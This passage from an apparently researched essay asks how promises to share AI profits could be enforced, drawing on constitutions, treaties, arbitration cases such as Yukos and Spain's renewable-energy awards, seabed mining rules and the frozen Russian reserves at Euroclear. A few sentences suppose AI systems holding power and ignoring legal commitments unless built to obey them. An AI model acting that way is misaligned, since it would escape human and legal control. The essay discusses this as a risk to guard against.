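Like Chad's term limit, many constitutions have not lasted. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006 except the United Kingdom, which has no single written one. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment rules. Of 792 constitutions, 192 were still in force in 2006. Half end within 18 years, and only 19% last 50.

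These figures imply that a constitution has about a 3.8% chance of ending in each of its first 18 years and a 3% chance in each of the next 32. Both rates are several times the tentative estimate of 0.5% a year for institutions founded to last, such as old charities. Lifespans also vary widely by region, with a mean of 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa.

Elkins and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate which features of a constitution, its country and its times are associated with a longer life, and found that ease of amendment was among the strongest predictors. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. They reason that a ruler who wants to do something the constitution forbids will amend it if he can, but otherwise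 may throw it out, as Getúlio Vargas did in Brazil in 1937, when the constitution would have stopped him from running for reelection.

An easily amended constitution may last because rulers can delete the parts they dislike, and a promise to give away $100 billion a year would be an obvious one to delete. Making only that clause hard to amend would help protect it from an ordinary government, but a ruler who wanted the money badly enough would then have a reason to replace the whole constitution.

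But a clause can carry over when a constitution is replaced. Elkins and colleagues compared old and new constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53, so drafters evidently keep much of what was there before. They are presumably most likely to keep a clause that pays most voters.

No outside party enforces a constitution against a government that commands the army. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution holds when enough people, especially among the elite, would resist a breach together. Someone who resists alone gets hurt and changes nothing, so people tend to give in unless they expect others to join them. A written rule helps them act together by making it clear when the ruler has broken it. A breach of "Each resident shall receive $1,000 every October" is much easier to see than a breach of "the benefits of AI shall be widely shared", because everyone notices in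 November if the money hasn't come.

Constitutions that the public ratified also lasted longer in democracies, though not in dictatorships. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a later book by the same researchers, concludes that flexibility, specificity and inclusion all help a constitution endure. Versteeg and Zackin find that many constitutions, including those of American states, are both specific and flexible. Voters in these places write detailed instructions and revise them often, which leaves officials less discretion than a vague principle would. A clause on AI wealth could similarly set an exact percentage that only voters can change.

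### Whether constitutional rights change spending

A clause can also stay in force for decades and have no effect. By 2012, 81% of countries had a constitutional right to education and 71% had one to healthcare. *Rights without Resources* (Chilton and Versteeg 2017) uses data on 196 countries' constitutions to test whether adopting these rights leads governments to spend more on schools and hospitals.

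Countries that adopt a right may differ in other ways from those that don't, which makes comparing them difficult. In a draft that covered 186 countries, Chilton and Versteeg first estimated how likely each country was to have the right, based on the other rights in its constitution. They then paired observations of countries with and without the right that were similar in this likelihood and in characteristics such as wealth, age of population and democracy. The right to education was associated with extra spending of 0.03% of national output, and the right to healthcare with 0.02%. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Chilton and Versteeg had decided that an effect of half a percent of output would be large enough to matter, and their results ruled out an increase of that size.

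Those estimates control for the previous year's spending, so they could miss a small effect that builds up over time. But a simpler comparison of changes in spending within each country, without that control, found no significant increase either. Some courts may still have made their governments spend more, but Chilton and Versteeg report that judges mostly grant relief only to the people who sue, and studies of Colombia and Brazil suggest that these are often people who can afford to go to court.

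Some constitutional rights do seem to affect how governments behave. In an earlier study, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg found that governments respect the rights to form unions and political parties more when the constitution protects them. They found no such effect for individual rights like free expression and freedom of movement. They argue that this is because a union already has members, money and leaders, so it can organize a response when the government violates its rights. If the government ignores a right to healthcare, the people affected have to find one another before they can organize.

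People owed $12 a year by an AI company would have the same trouble. A clause could give them an organization of their own, such as an elected council with a guaranteed budget and the right to sue for unpaid shares. It is uncertain whether this would work as well as it does for unions, because a government can respect a union's rights by leaving it alone but has to hand over money to respect a right to be paid. Mexico's experience is mildly encouraging because its unions can strike over unpaid profit shares, though for many years they didn't stop employers from shifting profits out of workers' reach.

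### Which shifts a clause could survive

A constitutional clause is the best way to protect a promised share of wealth from a new government. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's Permanent Fund under governors of both parties for half a century. To protect the payments to residents equally well, a clause would have to set the amount, require the state to pay it without a yearly vote, and let residents sue if it doesn't.

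A guarantee is less likely to survive under a new regime, but constitutions often outlast the regime that wrote them. Elkins and colleagues find that countries adopt a new constitution within three years of about half of all transitions toward democracy and a third of those toward dictatorship. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under Augusto Pinochet, survived the return to democracy with many amendments. A junta might also keep paying a popular dividend to buy support. But if it preferred to keep the money, a surviving clause would be little help in a country where judges feared the army.

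If the AI company outgrows the government, the clause still binds only the government. It can require officials to pass on whatever they collect, but it can't make a company pay taxes if the state is too weak to enforce them. Chad's oil companies couldn't move their wells, while an AI company might be able to run its systems from another country. If the state already owned shares in the company, a clause could stop legislators from selling them, but it couldn't stop a company beyond the reach of the courts from diluting them.

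A clause can restrain a state with overwhelming power only if the state's own people would refuse to break it. A clear and popular clause would make refusal more likely as long as the rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. It would protect foreigners much less, because constitutions usually promise money to a country's own people, and any foreigners included could not vote on an amendment to remove them. AI systems that held power themselves would have no reason to obey the clause unless someone had built them to.

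## Treaties, arbitration awards and states that refuse to pay

A treaty might protect foreigners better than a constitution can. The home country of our AI company could sign one, promising to collect a tenth of the company's profits and divide the money among all other countries by population. Some of the countries owed money would then be large enough to fight for it. At $12 per person, India would lose more than $17 billion a year if the payments stopped.

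The treaty could also name a tribunal, so that the debtor would not judge its own case. Repealing the promise at home would no longer end the debt, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state can't use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Legislators could still stop the payments. In the United States, for example, a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. But the country would still owe the money to the other parties to the treaty.

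### What current proposals offer

Governments have not yet drafted anything like this. Dennis and colleagues list several ways to distribute AI's proceeds, including cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund. They recommend a dedicated forum where governments could work out the more ambitious schemes, possibly hosted by the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One condition they discuss would require recipients to follow safety rules in order to receive benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, also combines redistributing gains and transferring technology with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

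Both proposals make sharing part of an exchange, so if the leading country stopped paying, the others could stop keeping their side of the deal, perhaps by restarting AI programs they had agreed to halt. That would worry the leader only while those programs could still catch up. A country that had paused for ten years would pose little threat by restarting, and would have to rely on tribunals and courts instead. The best evidence of how well those work comes from investment treaties, which let private investors take a government to arbitration and win money.

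### The Yukos award

No international tribunal can hear a case against a state that has not consented. In an investment treaty such as the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, a state consents in advance to arbitration with any investor from another member country. Russia signed that treaty and agreed to apply it provisionally, but never ratified it.

Russia privatized the state oil company Yukos in 1995 and 1996, and it became the country's largest private oil producer. In 2003 the authorities arrested its best-known owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and began a series of tax demands that came to more than $24 billion. When Yukos could not pay, the state auctioned its main production company for $9.37 billion to a newly created firm, which the state oil company Rosneft soon bought. According to the High Court of Justice's *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026), three companies that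 had held about 61% of Yukos took Russia to arbitration in The Hague. In July 2014 the tribunal found that Russia had broken the treaty. It reduced the damages by a quarter because Yukos had committed some tax fraud, but still awarded just over $50 billion.

The winner of an arbitration can enforce the award like a local judgment only after a national court recognizes it. The ICSID Convention of 1965 created an arbitration center at the World Bank and requires member states to treat the center's awards as final judgments of their own courts, so judges can't reopen the merits. The New York Convention of 1958 covers most other foreign awards and lets a court refuse recognition on a few narrow grounds, such as a missing arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy. Courts in the country where the arbitration took place can also annul these awards.

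Russia never ratified the ICSID Convention, so the Yukos shareholders had to enforce their awards under the New York Convention, and Russia used nearly every ground for resisting enforcement that it provides. Russia argued that it had never validly agreed to arbitrate. A Dutch district court accepted this and annulled the awards in 2016, but an appeal court restored them in 2020. Russia then claimed that the shareholders had won by fraud, until the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last appeal on October 17, 2025. The dispute over consent alone took seven years in the Dutch courts. A treaty on AI profits could avoid much of that delay if the state ratified it and explicitly accepted arbitration.

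The shareholders had begun their English case in January 2015, but it was on hold for years because of the Dutch one. In March 2026 Mr Justice Bright held that they could enforce the awards, except for about $50 million in legal costs. BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes his remark that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest". Russia would have no defense even if it could prove that the original owners had bought Yukos corruptly. Russia has permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*.

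American courts have moved more slowly. An appeals court sent the case back to a trial judge in December 2025 without deciding whether Russia was immune, according to Michelman & Robinson's *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume*. Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports that the trial court has since asked the shareholders why it should not pause their suit until a similar appeal ends.

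### Finding something to seize

A court's recognition of an award doesn't entitle the creditor to seize the state's property. Courts distinguish between a state's immunity from being judged and its immunity from execution, which protects much of its property from seizure even after it has lost. Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court dismisses state immunity defence to registration of ICSID arbitration awards* (2026) notes that English law draws this distinction. A state that joins the ICSID Convention gives up its immunity from being judged in recognition proceedings, but the convention expressly preserves its immunity from execution.

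In general, creditors can take only property that the state uses for commerce. They cannot take embassies or warships, and many countries give central bank reserves special protection. States can waive their immunity from execution in writing, but few do so for everything they own. Creditors also have to find commercial property in a country whose courts will help, and show that the state itself owns it.

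The Yukos shareholders' first success depended on that last point. They had seized the Benelux trademarks for Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya vodka from a Russian state company. In October 2020 a Dutch court released the trademarks because they belonged to the company and not the state, according to CIS Arbitration Forum's *Dutch Court Deals Enforcement Blow to Yukos Shareholders* (2021). Higher courts later sided with the shareholders, who sold 18 trademarks at auction for €1.6 million in June 2024. *Former Yukos Shareholders Achieve Milestone with €1.6 Million Auction* (2024), a statement from GML, the holding company that represents them, describes the sale as their first successful enforcement anywhere, ten years after the award.

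In London, the former Yukos shareholders have secured the debt with a charge over a plot that Russia bought in 2006 for £8.125 million, The Insider reports. They have also sought much larger sums in Belgium, asking a Brussels court in February 2026 to let them seize commercial Russian assets at Euroclear, the depository that holds most of Russia's frozen central bank reserves. The court refused on March 9, and their appeal was still pending in October, according to *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

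The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Russia owed the Yukos shareholders more than $65 billion with interest and penalties, and that they had recovered about $1.9 million. That is about $3 for every $100,000 owed. The debt has grown by an average of more than $3 million a day since 2014, so the shareholders have recovered less in twelve years than the debt grows in an average day.

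The creditors were determined, had excellent lawyers and won almost every important ruling after 2016, but Russia kept little commercial property where they could reach it. Russia's own courts didn't help either. According to GML, the tribunal had concluded that those courts bent to the government's will in order to bankrupt Yukos. OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research institute, considers full recovery unlikely, mainly because the sum is so large.

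### Spain's unpaid awards

Russia was unlikely to pay, since its government had destroyed the company on purpose. Spain, a democracy with independent courts, has also left awards unpaid. In the 2000s it attracted investors to wind and solar power with generous subsidies, then cut the subsidies after the financial crisis. *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) reports that investors have brought 52 claims under the Energy Charter Treaty and won 27, some of which Spain is still challenging. It counts between 15 and 24 unpaid awards, worth about $1.5 billion.

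Estimates of the debt depend on what they include. El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) puts it at €2.3 billion, while Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) says about €935 million is now enforceable. Even the higher figure is little more than 0.1% of Spain's yearly output, so the country could easily pay.

Spain's best excuse for not paying is that EU law forbids it. The European Commission decided in March 2025 that paying one award of €101 million would be illegal state aid, and the EU's highest court had already ruled against this kind of arbitration between an EU country and investors from another. Courts in the EU therefore won't enforce the awards, but courts in the United States, Britain and Australia have mostly rejected Spain's argument. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports 13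 American judgments against Spain by October 2026.

Spain made its first payment, of about €32 million, in June 2025. The Commission's objection didn't apply because the original investor was Japanese. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that won the payment, says the payment followed a worldwide search for Spanish assets. Belgian courts have since ordered the seizure of €482.4 million that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, was due to pay Spain's state air navigation company, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*. *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar* (Morcillo, August 2026) reported that the creditors had identified 400 assets they might seize.

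A state that trades widely and cares about its reputation may eventually pay, but it can delay for a decade or more. It can also find a legal excuse not to pay. For example, the home country of an AI company could promise by treaty to share the gains, later join a security pact that restricted payments to certain countries, and then argue that the pact prevented it from honoring the earlier treaty. A well-drafted promise would say which obligation prevails, although the parties to the later pact might not accept that.

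In one of the Spanish cases, Gibson Dunn's client, Blasket, had bought its claim from the Japanese investor. People owed small sums could similarly sell their claims to a specialist that would sue for all of them at once. But as Gómez and colleagues report, an English judge ruled in late 2025 that the winner of an ICSID award can't transfer it to someone else. That decision is open to appeal. Until higher courts settle the question, a treaty would do better to create one fund that owns the claim from the start.

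### When the loser is a great power

Russia and Spain lost arbitration cases to private investors. A dispute over a treaty on AI profits would more likely be between states, and the state in default might be among the most powerful in the world.

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in the country's harbors. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in April 1984. Three days earlier the United States had tried to exclude disputes with Central American countries from its acceptance of the court's authority. The court held that this came too late, because the United States had promised six months' notice of any such change. The United States then withdrew from the case, and in October 1985 gave notice that it would end its general acceptance of the court's authority.

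On June 27, 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law and must compensate Nicaragua. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the United States used its veto there. The General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, which had no practical effect. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. Nicaragua's next government, which was friendly to Washington and needed its aid, dropped the case in 1991 before the court had set an amount. Press reports had put the claim as high as $17 billion.

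China acted similarly in its dispute over the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines started an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, but China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea's resources. China called the award null and void and kept the bases it had built on disputed reefs. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, chose not to press the ruling and went to Beijing to seek investment. China let some Filipino fishermen return to a disputed shoal for a time, but its coast guard later drove many away.

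Neither state paid any money, though China's refusal has probably hurt it diplomatically. More than two dozen governments have called on it to comply, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. China's conduct at sea would have alarmed its neighbors even without a ruling, so it's hard to say how much of this the award caused. A power that wanted to keep $100 billion a year might accept far worse damage.

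Great powers do sometimes pay after losing an arbitration. In 2013 Russia seized a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and it boycotted the arbitration that followed. The tribunal ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, and in 2019 it settled with the Netherlands for €2.7 million. The sum was small, as the early payments under the Windfall Clause would be.

The United States has paid more when its opponent could hurt it. Brazil won a World Trade Organization case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators gave it the right to retaliate. Brazil announced that it would raise tariffs on American goods and suspend some American patents and copyrights, which would have cost the United States up to $829 million in the first year. The United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazil's cotton farmers, and in 2014 it paid a final $300 million. Antigua, a Caribbean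 island state, also won a World Trade Organization case, over online gambling, and the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but it has never used that right and the two countries have never settled. Unlike Antigua's, Brazil's market was large enough for American exporters to care about.

### Sharing the seabed

Countries have tried to share the gains of a new industry by treaty before anyone knew what it would earn. In the 1960s many expected companies to make fortunes from mining nodules of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared that the seabed beyond national waters and its minerals were the "common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license miners and share the proceeds.

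The terms were unusually specific. A mining company would pay the Authority $1 million a year until production began. It could then choose to pay 5% of the market value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower rate plus part of its profits. It would also have to offer the Authority a second site of equal value and sell its technology on fair terms to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The Enterprise could develop the second site, and rich states would help finance its first mine. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

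The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and by 1993 almost all the countries that had ratified were developing ones. They had a generous promise from states that mostly had no means of keeping it. So they renegotiated, and an agreement of 1994 overrides the original rules wherever the two conflict:

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by miners | Rates written into the treaty | Rates to be set later, in line with those for mining on land |
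| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise | No compulsory sale |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states help to finance it | No duty to finance it |
| Production limits | Yes | No |
| Influence of rich states | Limited | Groups of states can block decisions, and the United States has a guaranteed council seat if it joins |

The bargain partly worked. Germany, Japan, Britain and the European Union all joined, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States won most of the concessions it had asked for and signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the agreement or the convention, so the country remains free of the obligations.

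The United States is now using that freedom. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the American ocean agency sped up applications by letting companies seek exploration and mining rights together. China and the head of the Seabed Authority objected that nobody may mine the international seabed outside the convention, to which the United States replies that it never joined the convention.

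The same American law, passed in 1980, originally taxed seabed minerals at 0.75% of their market value and set up a trust fund to hold the money for sharing under a future treaty. No commercial mining took place before the tax expired ten years later. Trump's order still asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible, but it did not specify a rate or a recipient.

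The convention still gives its members some leverage. It bars them from recognizing rights to minerals taken outside its rules, and The Metals Company has planned to process its first nodules in Japan, which is a member. If Japan turned the nodules away, the company would need another plant. But Japan also wants the metals and an alliance with the United States.

Another part of the convention kept its fixed payment rates. States that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must share some of the value with other members. They pay nothing for five years, then 1%, rising by one percentage point each year to 7%. Coastal states accepted this in return for recognition of their rights to the outer shelf, so a state that refused to pay would put those rights in question. As far as is publicly known, no payment has yet fallen due, so the rule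 is untested.

Vaguer promises have achieved less. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 says that space exploration shall benefit all countries, but it set no payment that poorer countries could claim. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that these countries still lag behind in using space technology for their economies.

### Leaving a treaty

A state that regrets a treaty can often leave lawfully. Most treaties contain a withdrawal clause, usually with a short notice period. The law of the sea convention requires a year's notice, and the ICSID Convention, which Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela all left after investors sued them, requires six months. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. When a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention generally forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies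 a right to leave. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause, and the UN replied that it could not.

Some treaties have a sunset clause, which keeps certain obligations in force after a state leaves. Spain's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on April 17, 2025, but existing investments remain protected until 2045, as Gómez and colleagues explain. Russia ended its provisional application of the treaty in 2009, and investments made before then are protected until 2029.

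The length of this period matters a lot when profits grow fast. Suppose our company's home country gives notice when profits are still $10 billion a year, and five years later they reach $1 trillion and stay there. With a year's notice, the country could leave after paying one or two billion dollars. With a twenty-year sunset clause, it would still owe $100 billion a year for the last fifteen years, a total of $1.5 trillion.

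However, the states that agreed to a sunset clause can try to undo it. In 2024 nearly all EU members declared that the Energy Charter's clause did not protect investors from one EU country against another, and the investors had no vote on the declaration. In a treaty on AI profits, the leading state could similarly offer other governments something they wanted, such as cheap access to its AI systems, if they agreed to end the payments to their citizens. A fund that held the claim to those payments in its own name would be harder to bypass if the treaty required the fund's consent to any change.

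### A promise by the AI company's home country

If the home country were the United States, its president would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty. That requirement has kept the country out of the law of the sea convention since 1994. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but a successor could usually end it just as easily.

The country could ratify the treaty, pay for some years and then stop. The other governments could win their case, and the country could ignore the ruling. States usually can't enforce a judgment against another state in a national court, because the ICSID Convention covers only disputes between a state and a foreign investor, and the New York Convention was designed mainly for commercial awards. Even if courts did help and the country had $20 billion of commercial property abroad, the creditors could seize about ten weeks'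 worth of payments, and only once.

The beneficiaries would do better if the company also signed and accepted liability if its government failed to pay. A private company has no sovereign immunity, and it can't hide its sales from its customers. If foreign customers paid it $1.5 trillion a year, courts in their countries could order them to send the first $100 billion to the beneficiaries' fund. The Belgian seizure of payments due to Spain's air navigation company worked similarly.

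The company could respond by cutting off any country that intercepted its payments. A country whose hospitals ran on the company's systems might give in within days. The treaty should therefore require all members to intercept payments together, so that the company could retaliate only by giving up most of its foreign market at once. That threat resembles Brazil's tariffs more than the Yukos shareholders' search for assets. It would last as long as the company earned much of its income abroad. The company could do without foreign customers if machines at home came to produce nearly everything it and its owners wanted.

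The treaty would help most after an ordinary change of government. New leaders could not cancel the debt by passing a law, and a long sunset clause would outlast several governments. A revolution would not cancel the debt either, since international law treats the state as the same debtor under any regime. But the debt could still be hard to collect. After the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' foreign bonds in 1918, France did not obtain a settlement from Russia until 1996, and the $400 million it received covered only a small part of what its citizens had lost.

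A home country with overwhelming power could ignore the tribunal, as the United States and China did with much less power. It could also protect the company from foreign courts and forbid it to pay. The treaty would then hold only if people inside that country, or AI agents designed to obey treaties, refused to carry out the breach.

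## Who holds the assets: custody and the frozen Russian reserves

Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, while the Yukos shareholders were still looking for Russian property to seize. Within days, Western governments cut Russia off from around $300 billion of its reserves. They didn't have to search for the money, because institutions in their own countries kept the records of who owned it. The beneficiaries of an AI company's promise could seek the same advantage by having someone outside the company's control hold the assets.

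### A chain of ledgers

A share or bond is now usually an entry in a ledger rather than a paper certificate, and the owner's claim to it often runs through several ledgers. Suppose our AI company is American and has given a tenth of its shares to a fund in Kenya. The company's own register probably lists Cede & Co. instead of the fund, as it would for most listed American shares. Cede & Co. acts for the Depository Trust Company in New York, the central depository for American securities. The depository's ledger credits the shares to a large bank, that bank's ledger credits them to a bank in Nairobi, and only the Nairobi bank's ledger names the fund.

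Each of these institutions can block the fund's use of its shares, and each answers to at least one government:

| Link | What it can do to the owner | Who can order it to |
|---|---|---|
| The company that issued the shares | Cancel or dilute them, or pay no dividends | The state where it is incorporated |
| Central depository | Refuse to record a transfer or pass on a payment | The state where it sits |
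| Custodian banks | Ignore the owner's instructions | Their home states, and any state whose currency or markets they need |

An opponent can block the owner by controlling any one link, because the owner needs all of them to cooperate. If the company, the depository and the two banks each have an independent 2% chance of blocking the fund in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

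Iran's central bank held $1.75 billion of bonds through Clearstream, a depository in Luxembourg, but Clearstream held them through an account at Citibank in New York. In 2012 Congress passed a law that made those bonds available to victims of attacks linked to Iran, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016.

Euroclear Bank, in Brussels, is one of the largest institutions in these chains. Its *Annual report 2025* describes it as a "digital notary" for securities issued through it. The bank holds about €21 trillion of assets for some 1,800 financial institutions, including central banks.

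### How Russia's reserves came to be in Brussels

On February 28, 2022, the EU banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves. The United States, Britain, Japan and others took similar steps at about the same time. The freeze covered almost half of the $643 billion in reserves that Russia had reported that month. According to Meduza (2026), the frozen assets came to €260 billion, of which about €190 billion was at Euroclear.

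So much of Russia's reserves was at Euroclear partly because Russia had been trying to escape American sanctions. In 2018 its central bank sold most of its US government bonds and moved into euros, yuan and gold. By January 2022 it held about a third of its reserves in euros and only 11% in dollars. Central banks keep much of their foreign currency in bonds, and Euroclear is one of two main depositories for international bonds. The shift made Russia less dependent on the United States but more dependent on the EU, which was little help once the two acted together. Russia could still use its yuan and the gold in its own vaults.

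Most of the bonds have since turned into cash. When a bond matures, its issuer repays Euroclear, which would normally pass the money on to the owner. Sanctions forbid this, so the cash accumulates at Euroclear, according to its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). By the end of September 2026 Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets, according to РИА Новости's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). That total includes assets belonging to private Russian investors.

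Euroclear invests the cash and earned €5 billion from it in 2025. Russia receives none of this. An EU rule adopted in May 2024 requires Euroclear to hand over most of the profits made since February 15 of that year, which the EU uses to support Ukraine. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports payments of about €6.6 billion, with another €1.4 billion due in July. The profits also back an earlier European loan to Ukraine (Zoria, 2026, *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan*). Euroclear keeps the profits it doesn't hand over as a buffer against losses.

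### Freezing and confiscating

A freeze stops owners from using their property, while confiscation gives it to someone else. International law lets a state respond to another state's wrongdoing with some measures that would otherwise be illegal, but these should be reversible as far as possible. A government can reverse a freeze by lifting it, but it can't easily return money it has confiscated and spent. Confiscating central bank reserves is even harder to justify because they have special immunity.

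The EU has a separate argument for taking the profits. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the Council of the European Union says that Russia still owns its claim against Euroclear, but not the cash building up on Euroclear's balance sheet. Similarly, a customer who deposits money in a bank has a right to repayment, but the bank owns the money and can lend it out. On this view, the profits the EU has taken never belonged to Russia.

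The difference between freezing reserves and confiscating them matters less the longer the freeze lasts. If Russia got €200 billion back after ten years without interest, when it could have earned 3% a year, the repayment would be worth about €149 billion in today's money, a loss of about a quarter.

### The decisions of December 2025

For nearly four years the freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 EU members had to renew every six months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that one veto could have forced the EU to return the money. On December 12, 2025, the EU replaced this arrangement with a regulation that required only a qualified majority (typically 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population) because it was based on an emergency clause for economic difficulties.

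The regulation bans transfers to the Russian central bank until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Governments must then amend the regulation to wind it down. A single government could once free the money by withholding its vote, but now it has to persuade most of the others. Anyone designing a fund for AI profits must also decide what happens to the money if nobody can agree.

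A court may strike down the change. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy, so the EU had no power to adopt it under an economic clause. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The European Commission had also wanted to use the cash itself for a "reparations loan". Euroclear would have lent the money to the EU, which would have lent it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would have repaid it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would have kept its claim against Euroclear, so the Commission did not regard this as confiscation. Belgium feared that if the freeze ended early, or Russia won in court, Euroclear would owe Russia money it no longer had. Euroclear's core capital is about €9 billion, less than a twentieth of the frozen sum.

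Belgium's resistance was the main reason the plan failed, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025). EU leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine. The European Council (2025) said the assets would stay frozen until Ukraine received reparations, and reserved the right to use them to repay the loan.

### Russia's response and the position in late 2026

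Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow on the day the EU adopted the regulation. It claimed €181.5 billion for the assets and €18.6 billion for lost income, according to Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026). The court held closed hearings and granted the whole claim in May 2026. Another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July.

EU courts won't enforce that ruling, but Euroclear works with banks around the world. Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports* notes that Russia could pursue Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan. Euroclear has asked a Belgian court to block such attempts. On July 23 the EU also changed its rules so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian rulings elsewhere, according to Коммерсантъ's *Echos* (2026). Russia's central bank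 suspects that Euroclear helped write the change and has asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff for the documents. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027.

Russia also has leverage, because EU investors own businesses there. It has seized some of these businesses or forced their sale, and in September 2025 President Putin signed a decree to speed up such sales.

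European governments still disagree about what to do with the frozen Russian reserves. Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked in August 2026 to reopen the question, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). In October, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, said he had warned other leaders that even talk of taking the money could have legal consequences, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that no amount of capital would let it survive a confiscation, Kommersant reported.

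*Авансовый грабеж* (Сечкин and Фенин, 2026) describes one idea for getting around Belgium's objections, which is to move the frozen Russian assets off Euroclear's balance sheet. But on November 18 the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion instead of using the assets, according to *EU ambassador says Russia’s frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026). On December 3, *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged that governments had made no progress.

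### Holding a powerful state to account

Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto at the UN Security Council, yet it has been unable to get its frozen reserves back for almost five years. Because the money was held outside Russia, Euroclear only had to stop making payments. If the home country of our AI company left a large deposit abroad as security for its promise, other countries could in principle punish a default just as easily.

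The deposit would have to be enormous. At an interest rate of 5%, saving $100 billion a year by defaulting would be worth $2 trillion today. That is roughly nine times what Euroclear holds for Russia, and losing the use of its reserves has not persuaded Russia to end the war. A government that planned to default could also withdraw an ordinary deposit first. Escrow would prevent this, but after the Russian case, governments would probably be reluctant to lock up so much money in another country.

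Custodians have also been better at withholding money than delivering it. Euroclear's contributions from its profits total about €8 billion, equivalent to 4% of the Russian assets it holds, including the payment due in July 2026. European governments have not agreed to give Ukraine the assets themselves, although nearly all of them support Ukraine.

This is another reason for an AI company to hand over shares at the start. If the company still owned the shares and a foreign custodian could only freeze them, the beneficiaries might wait for years, as Ukraine has. If the beneficiaries' fund owned the shares, the company would have to persuade the custodian to act against the fund, and the custodian's reluctance to touch other people's property would protect the beneficiaries.

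### At the custodian's mercy

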